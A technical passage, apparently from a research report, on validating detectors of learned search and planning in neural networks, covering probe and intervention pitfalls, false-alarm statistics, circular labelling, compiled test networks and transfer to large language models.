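**Probes.** In the two-arm graph with goal C, the probe would try to read B at the last position before the network outputs A. If the graph is fixed, B always comes before C, so a linear probe can learn to output B whenever the goal is C, even if its only input is the goal token. The researcher can control for this by training the same probe on the raw input and counting only the accuracy above that baseline. This false positive shouldn't occur when every prompt contains a new graph with shuffled names, because the goal's name carries no information about B.

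**Interventions.** Replacing B with E should change the answer from A to D. This is the strongest evidence of the three, but the researcher first has to find where the network stores B. The tree network has six layers and 48 positions in its prompt, which makes 288 places to try. Suppose that at each place a network that doesn't search had a 1% chance of appearing to pass, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success would then be

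$$1 - 0.99^{288} \approx 94\%$$

The detector should therefore choose the place on one half of the inputs and use only the other half for its verdict.

A replacement activation can also carry a cue that the network uses as a shortcut. If the donor graph has an extra edge on the arm that leads to D, the new activation may contain that cue as well as E, and a network that follows the cue would switch to D. Donor graphs with the extra edge on the other arm would reveal this shortcut.

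Testing a network on deeper graphs can mislead a detector in both directions. The two-layer connectivity networks of Ye and colleagues are reliable only up to nine edges, so a detector that tested one at ten edges would return "no search" even though the network computes reachability correctly up to its limit. A network that follows a planted cue, such as an extra edge on the correct arm, could pass at any depth if the test graphs contain the cue.

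This third kind of detector is also hard to score because a control's label often rests on the control's failure on carefully chosen graphs. If the detector uses similar graphs, it repeats the test that produced the label, so its agreement with the label is no evidence that it works on other networks.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the test set contains 40 networks that search and 60 controls that don't, all equally accurate. The detector flags 36 of the searching networks and 6 of the controls.

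| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching networks | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Controls | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The detector's sensitivity, the share of searching networks it flags, is 36/40 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of controls it does not flag, is 54/60 = 0.90.

Now suppose that someone applies it to 1,000 new networks, of which 5% search. It would flag 45 of the 50 that search, but also 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, would be right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

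$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of networks that search, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. A "no search" verdict would be much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged networks would be searching. In the test set, 36 of the 42 alarms were right, but that high share comes from having 40% searching networks in the collection. Nobody knows the right value of $p$ for large models, so a report should give the share of correct alarms for several values.

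The test set is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is wide, from about 4% to 21%. If 5% of the new networks search and the sensitivity is 0.90, the share of alarms that are correct could be from 19% to 56%.

**No false alarms at all** would be better, but 60 controls still leave a lot of room. The largest false alarm rate that would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

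$$(1-f)^{60} = 0.05$$

which gives $f \approx 4.9\%$. With that rate, about half of the alarms among the 1,000 new networks would still be wrong. For 90% of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%, and confirming this at the same level of confidence would take a clean record on roughly 570 independent controls.

Independent controls are expensive, because extra seeds are not fully independent cases. Suppose that the 60 controls come from six recipes with ten seeds each. If the detector always gives the same verdict on every seed of a recipe, the trial has really tested six cases, and a clean record is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39%. A common approximation for the cases in between is

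$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of networks, $m$ the number of seeds per recipe, and $\rho$ the correlation between verdicts on seeds of the same recipe. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 controls are worth about 11 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 24%. The same applies to Sun and Toneva's 600 networks, which all derive from six programs. More inputs from the same network don't solve the problem either.

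The average can also hide where the false alarms come from. Suppose the 60 controls are 20 networks that memorised their training graphs, 20 trained on a fixed graph and 20 that follow a heuristic. If all six false alarms are in the fixed-graph group, the false-alarm rate is 30% there and 0% in the other two. Among new networks that mostly store routes in their weights, only 14% of the alarms would be correct. A language model that learned a real road map in training could be one of these networks, and the 10% average would be far too low for it.

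### When the labels come from the same tools

All of these figures depend on the labels being right. Researchers label trained networks with probes, patching and similar tools, and the detector may use the same ones. If the label and the detector's answer are wrong in the same way, the answer counts as a success.

Suppose that 6 of the 40 networks labelled "searching" in the example don't search. Their activations contain the path as a by-product, which misled both the researcher who labelled them and the detector, so nothing in the trial's results would show the mistake. The detector has then found 30 of the 34 networks that do search and raised 12 false alarms on the 66 that don't. Its sensitivity is still 88%, but its false alarm rate is 18% instead of 10%, and the share of alarms on the new networks that are correct falls from 32% to 20%.

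Even careful analysis may not settle the label. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that algorithms and circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) have a many-to-many relationship, so more than one explanation can fit the same network. Some networks are also only partly explained. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that its Sokoban network sometimes moves one box partway, turns to another and then returns to the first, and the paper's account of the algorithm doesn't explain this behaviour. A small change in an obstacle's shape can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* calls its evidence for search in another Sokoban network "suggestive". Running a detector on either network would be interesting, but if it disagreed with the label, we couldn't tell whether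 the detector or the label was wrong.

The simplest safeguard is to use different evidence for the label and for the detector. A probe-based detector should be tested against labels based on interventions and on failures that the proposed algorithm predicts. For a detector that intervenes on the path, the label might come from the weights or from limits on what the architecture can compute. This reduces the overlap between label and detector but can't remove it, since all these methods may miss the same unfamiliar algorithm.

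A newer way to get labels is to extract a whole program from a trained network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates a small transformer into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. The size of the first translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the researchers remove every piece that has little effect on the output and try to replace the rest with simple, readable operations. They accept the program if its predictions match the network's at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

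A program decompiled from a graph network would be a very useful label, because anyone could read it and see whether it follows edges. But decompilation mostly succeeds on networks that also work on inputs longer than those in training, and it fails on the others. If researchers labelled only the networks they could decompile, the collection would contain few networks that rely on messy heuristics, and those networks are the most important controls. A failed extraction shouldn't count as a "no search" label either. The pruning step also relies on interventions, so the labels aren't fully independent of a detector that intervenes. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues highlight programs that count symbols, copy text and match brackets, so it is unclear how well the method would handle pathfinding.

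### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Another way to avoid the circularity is to choose the algorithm first and then build a network that runs it, so that no probe or patch is needed to establish the label. This is easy for undirected connectivity. Ye and colleagues prove that their simplified transformer computes connectivity correctly, up to its capacity, when every attention matrix is set to the identity.

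For other tasks, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A `select` operation marks which positions match a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. Together they become an attention head, while operations on single positions become MLPs. The compiler places operations in layers so that each result is computed after the results it depends on.

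To build a network that steps back from the goal, a researcher could store both ends of each edge at one position and write

```
match    = select(target, current, ==)
previous = aggregate(match, source)
```

In the two-arm graph, `current` starts as C, so the program selects the edge B→C and copies B. Repeating the two lines with `current` set to B gives A, and each repetition needs another attention layer. If the graph also had the edge X→B, two edges would lead into B and the average would mix A and X, so a program for directed graphs has to keep a set of candidates.

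The control can also be a compiled program. RASP has an operation that counts matches, and a researcher could use it to count the edges that leave each neighbour of S and choose the neighbour with more. If the test graphs have an extra edge on the correct arm, the control and the search program both give the right answer, but they are certain to use different algorithms.

Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones. Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. One of its example networks, which computes how often the letter "x" has appeared so far, has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the only values that the network computes. Networks that learn from data usually don't separate their variables this cleanly, so a probe could do very well on compiled networks and still be useless on trained ones. Lindner and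 colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The compressed network seems to have replaced a separate direction for each target position with a single number. This change might not affect whether the network counts as doing search, but the program no longer guarantees that label, so someone has to check the network again.

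**Training a network to match a program.** Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, keep the program but let gradient descent find the weights. They assign each step of the program to a component of the network and train on three requirements:

- The network gives the right answer.
- Replacing the activation of an assigned component with one from another input changes the answer as the same swap would in the program.
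- Replacing the activation of any other component leaves the answer unchanged.

They added the third requirement to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer, even though the network was accurate and passed the second test. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs, and their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

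Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on the connections between components, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, although an earlier comparison on fewer tasks had found little difference between them. But they also noticed that their networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks met the second and third requirements perfectly on the validation data. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, so part of its poor result may come from how the test networks were trained. Another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't handicap every such method.

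A search detector could gain an unfair advantage in a similar way, because these networks are trained so that swapping an intermediate step has exactly the predicted effect. A detector that performs the same swaps should do unusually well on them, so building networks around a known algorithm doesn't fully remove the circularity. The labels aren't perfect either. Components outside the circuit had no effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced their activations with averages, but some did when they replaced them with zeros. This may mean that the labelled circuits aren't entirely correct, though many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable. Each network is also very small and contains only one circuit, whereas a language model does many things at once.

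Built networks are most useful early in testing. If a detector can't distinguish the compiled search program from the compiled edge counter, there is no need to spend months reverse engineering trained networks to test it. If it can, a report should give its scores separately for compiled networks, networks trained to match a program, and ordinary trained networks. A sharp drop from one group to the next would suggest that the detector depends on how the networks were made.

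## Apply the detector to larger language models

A good score on small networks justifies trying a detector on a language model, but we can't use it to predict how often the detector will be wrong there, because a language model differs in several ways from the networks in the test collection. Failures on small networks probably predict performance on language models better than successes do. If a detector misclassifies stored routes as search in a small network trained on one fixed graph, it is likely to make the same mistake on a language model, which has stored far more from its training data.

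### What changes in a larger model

Larger models have more attention heads, and several can share a job. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models that read the first line of a couplet and write a second line that rhymes with it. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline after it. To find the heads responsible, they replaced heads' outputs at the newline with outputs from a couplet with a different rhyme. Replacing any single head's output had no measurable effect, and replacing those of the three most likely heads together had almost none. Replacing the outputs of five heads produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best layer. A detector that tests one head at a time would have missed these heads, although it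 works well in a network with one head per layer.

Overlapping features make it harder to tell what an activation represents. Nainani and colleagues found features that met their criteria for planning even though, of the ten tokens each feature promoted most, only one appeared later in the output and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task.

**Natural-language input** has no fixed layout. For example, Qwen and Llama models treat a comma and newline at the end of a line as one token, while Gemma models treat them as two. A detector that always read the token before the one containing the newline would find the rhyme word in some models and a comma in others. Real words also let a model use information learned in training, so it may not need to follow the connections in the prompt.

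**Researchers don't know in advance where a larger language model will plan.** In a star graph, the network has to look ahead at the first step, so the researcher knows which token to examine. Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising on similar programming tasks, and even from one token to the next. A detector that examined a few random tokens could easily miss the ones where the model plans.

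Several mechanisms can produce the same answer. If a model can both recall a route and find it by search, blocking the search may leave the answer unchanged. A detector that relies on this intervention would then miss the search.

Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained models to trace 20-edge paths back from the goal in text. A detector confined to one forward pass would miss such a search, so someone also has to examine the text. Telling a model not to write its reasoning doesn't always work. Xu and colleagues had to leave Qwen2.5-7B out of their prompting tests because it kept explaining its steps despite such instructions.

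### What a full extraction would cost

The extraction method in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* needs up to $L n^2 m F$ forward passes. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. For one prompt of 1,000 tokens, and perturbing only the 1,000 positions, the formula gives

$$64 \times 1{,}000^2 \times 1 \times 1{,}000 = 6.4 \times 10^{10}$$

passes, almost 4,000 times the limit for one input to the small network. Each pass is also far more expensive. Training on a token costs about three times as much as a forward pass over it, so this is roughly the computation needed to train the model on 21 trillion tokens.

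The formula assumes one attention head per layer, and large models have dozens, but it gives only an upper limit. Finding the important attention entries alone would still take 128 million passes, two for each entry.

Short prompts need much less computation. With 100 tokens, the limit falls to 64 million passes, about as much computation as training on two billion tokens. This might be practical for a few small graphs, but not for routine use on ordinary text.

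Saparov and colleagues suggest using the method on small models to develop ideas that researchers can then test separately in larger ones. This seems more realistic, because a researcher who already suspects that a model works backward from the goal can test for that step without reconstructing everything else.

### How far language models can look ahead

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between small networks and language models, because they trained both on the same star graphs, with one arm length and one number of arms at a time. For each arm length, they tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. The table shows how many of these five versions each model learned.

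| Model | Training graphs | 3 edges | 4 edges | 5 edges | 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The best fine-tuned models reached their limit of five edges only with some numbers of arms. At five edges, GPT-4o learned the task with two, three, five and ten arms but performed at chance with four, while Qwen3-32B learned it only with four and five. Four arms should not be harder than ten for a model that works backward from the goal, so some of these failures are probably due to luck in training. More training runs might succeed in the five-edge cases that failed, and perhaps at six edges.

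Graph size doesn't explain the limit. GPT-4o solves a star with ten three-edge arms, which has 31 nodes, but fails on a star with two six-edge arms, which has only 13.

OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it with prompts alone. With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 on five-edge arms and 0.63 on six-edge arms. The longest arms on which it did detectably better than chance had seven edges.

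A model needs to succeed on only one of the five versions for an arm length to count as reached. But the metric's strict significance threshold is harder to meet when the test is small, and Xu and colleagues tested the GPT models on only 100 graphs per version, compared with 2,048 for the Qwen models.

The test's small size affects the result for GPT-5.4. Without examples in the prompt, the model's skill on six-edge arms was 0.10, 0.20, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.17 for the five numbers of arms. None of these scores passes the threshold, so Xu and colleagues put the model's limit at five edges in this setting. But together the scores amount to about 207 correct answers out of 500, which is more than seven standard deviations above the roughly 138 expected from guessing. The limit should therefore be at least six edges.

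**The error analysis** supports the idea that fine-tuned models learn a real procedure. For each wrong answer, let $d_1$ be its distance from the start and $d_2$ its distance from the goal. On arms of $m$ edges, the answer is further along the correct arm if

$$d_1 \neq 1 \quad\text{and}\quad d_2 < m-1$$

(Xu and colleagues print the number of arms, $k$, in place of $m$, apparently by mistake.) When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on longer arms than it had trained on, 95% of its errors were of this kind, as one would expect if it stepped backward and ran out of steps. Models that had only learned to name some neighbour of the start didn't make this error. A detector should therefore examine wrong answers too.

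The share of such errors was smaller in more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models learn several strategies at once, but they don't test this.

The abstract and main text seem inconsistent about how far models trained on five-edge arms can extend their strategy. Qwen3-32B reached eight edges, which the abstract gives as the overall maximum, but according to the main text, GPT-4o extends its strategy by four edges, which would make nine.

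Xu and colleagues conclude that current language models have trouble discovering long searches when training rewards only the final answer. If the same is true of other tasks, models may have to write out complex plans, which people could then monitor. They do not rule out deeper planning within a forward pass, and they add that more training data might raise the limit.

Because they trained each model on a single depth, their experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary training, which mixes short problems with long ones. The version of GPT-5.4 they tested dates from March 2026, and newer models may reach greater depths.

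### A planning detector for pretrained models

Nainani and colleagues built their detector for pretrained language models and tried it on Gemma-2-2B. It uses features from sparse autoencoders, the tool that located individual connections in the maze networks. A feature counts as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria:

1. **Future-token encoding.** The feature directly promotes a token that the model will write later. To check this, the detector converts the feature's direction into scores for the vocabulary and looks for the token among the top few.
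2. **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the detector calls this improvisation.

In one example, the model wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, using `key=lambda x: x[1]`. Just before it wrote the comma that introduces this expression, a feature promoted the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

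Testing every feature at every position would be slow. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, one prompt would need about 42 million tests (Nainani and colleagues report 4.2 million, which doesn't match the factors they give). The detector therefore selects 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position that reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. It then groups the combinations that promote the same later token and suppresses each group as a whole.

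Nainani and colleagues applied the detector to 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. They found that the base model often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong token, and they conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The base model might also have failed more of the planning tasks because they are harder.

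Some cases are undecided because the later token already appears in the prompt, so the feature may only reflect attention to that earlier occurrence. Others are undecided because suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense. In one case it produced a stream of "the", which could mean either that a plan disappeared or that the intervention damaged the model.

Even a clear "planning" verdict doesn't show that the model searched. The model has probably seen the sorting expression many times and could be recalling it whole. A feature for the last part of the expression could then influence the first part even if the model compared no alternatives. Nobody knows the correct verdicts for these programming tasks, so the results can't show how often the detector mistakes recall for search.

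Graph-trained networks could help answer this, but the detector would need changes. The edge list contains every node name, so under the current rule every later node would count as undecided. One solution is to use different tokens for the prompt and the answer, such as a, b and c in the edge list and A, B and C in the path.

The network would also have to write whole paths, and the arms would need at least four edges. Suppose the correct path is S → A → B → C → G, where G is the goal. The detector should look for C when the network is about to write A. Looking for G would prove little, because suppressing the goal could change the answer of any network that uses it, including one that works as a lookup table. B would be too close to A, because no token comes between them.

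A network that steps back from G should have a feature for C at that point, and suppressing that feature should make the network output a wrong path. A network that guesses an arm and then looks up one edge at a time should have no such feature. A network that has memorised whole routes would be the most informative test. If the detector flags this network too, its results on Gemma can't distinguish search from recall.

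Someone would first have to extract suitable features from the small networks. *GraphGhost* (2025) shows that this is feasible by tracing how features contribute to the answer in a toy model that finds shortest paths. It uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

### Will the same mechanisms appear in larger models?

One reason to expect the detector to transfer to larger language models is that similar mechanisms recur across models. Stepping backward from the goal appears in the tree network, in the attention of small networks trained on star graphs, and probably in the errors of fine-tuned language models. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that similar circuits, such as induction heads, recur across models of different sizes. Hanna and Ameisen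 (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a small Gemma model and a much larger Claude model use similar-looking circuits to answer questions that require several linked facts.

But Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning doesn't work the same way across tasks. They count a word as planned only if the model's features for it cause the model both to write it later and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. In a sentence about someone who handles financial records, Qwen3-14B wrote "an" partly because it already had features for "accountant". In couplets, changing the rhyme features often changed the rhyme, but the words before it didn't clearly prepare for the new one. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that reduce their training loss most.

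Differences between model families are another problem. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced the activations there, in all layers, with those from a couplet with another rhyme:

| Model | Completions that switched to the other rhyme |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% |

Only Gemma relied on the information at the newline, while the other two models continued to use the rhyme word. A probe at the newline would therefore suggest a plan in all three models, even though only Gemma uses one there. The experiment covered five pairs of prompts, but the difference is very large.

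The algorithm a model learns for graph tasks also depends on the training data and format. The same architecture learned to follow connections or count edges depending on its training graphs, and the order of the edges changed how the tree network worked. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether language models search for relevant edges or extract larger pieces of the graph, and that it is unclear whether one account can explain both.

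On this evidence, a detector that looks for one attention pattern is unlikely to work well on larger language models. A detector that changes an intermediate step and predicts the new answer has a better chance, because it doesn't depend on which heads carry out the step.

Networks that play games can serve as intermediate cases. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that in a chess network, blocking one attention head's weight between the squares of a future move and the next move did more damage than blocking all of the head's other weights. He suspected that planning in language models would look much less clean. Even the simpler Sokoban networks have parts that researchers can't explain.

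The open models in Xu's experiments offer a closer intermediate test. Qwen3-32B learned five-edge stars with four arms but only guessed on those with three, so two copies fine-tuned on these nearly identical tasks could serve as a candidate searcher and a candidate control. Accuracy alone would distinguish them, so researchers should also train a third copy to memorise a fixed set of three-arm graphs and answer those correctly. They would then confirm the labels by intervening on the path, and use them to test a detector that relies on other evidence.
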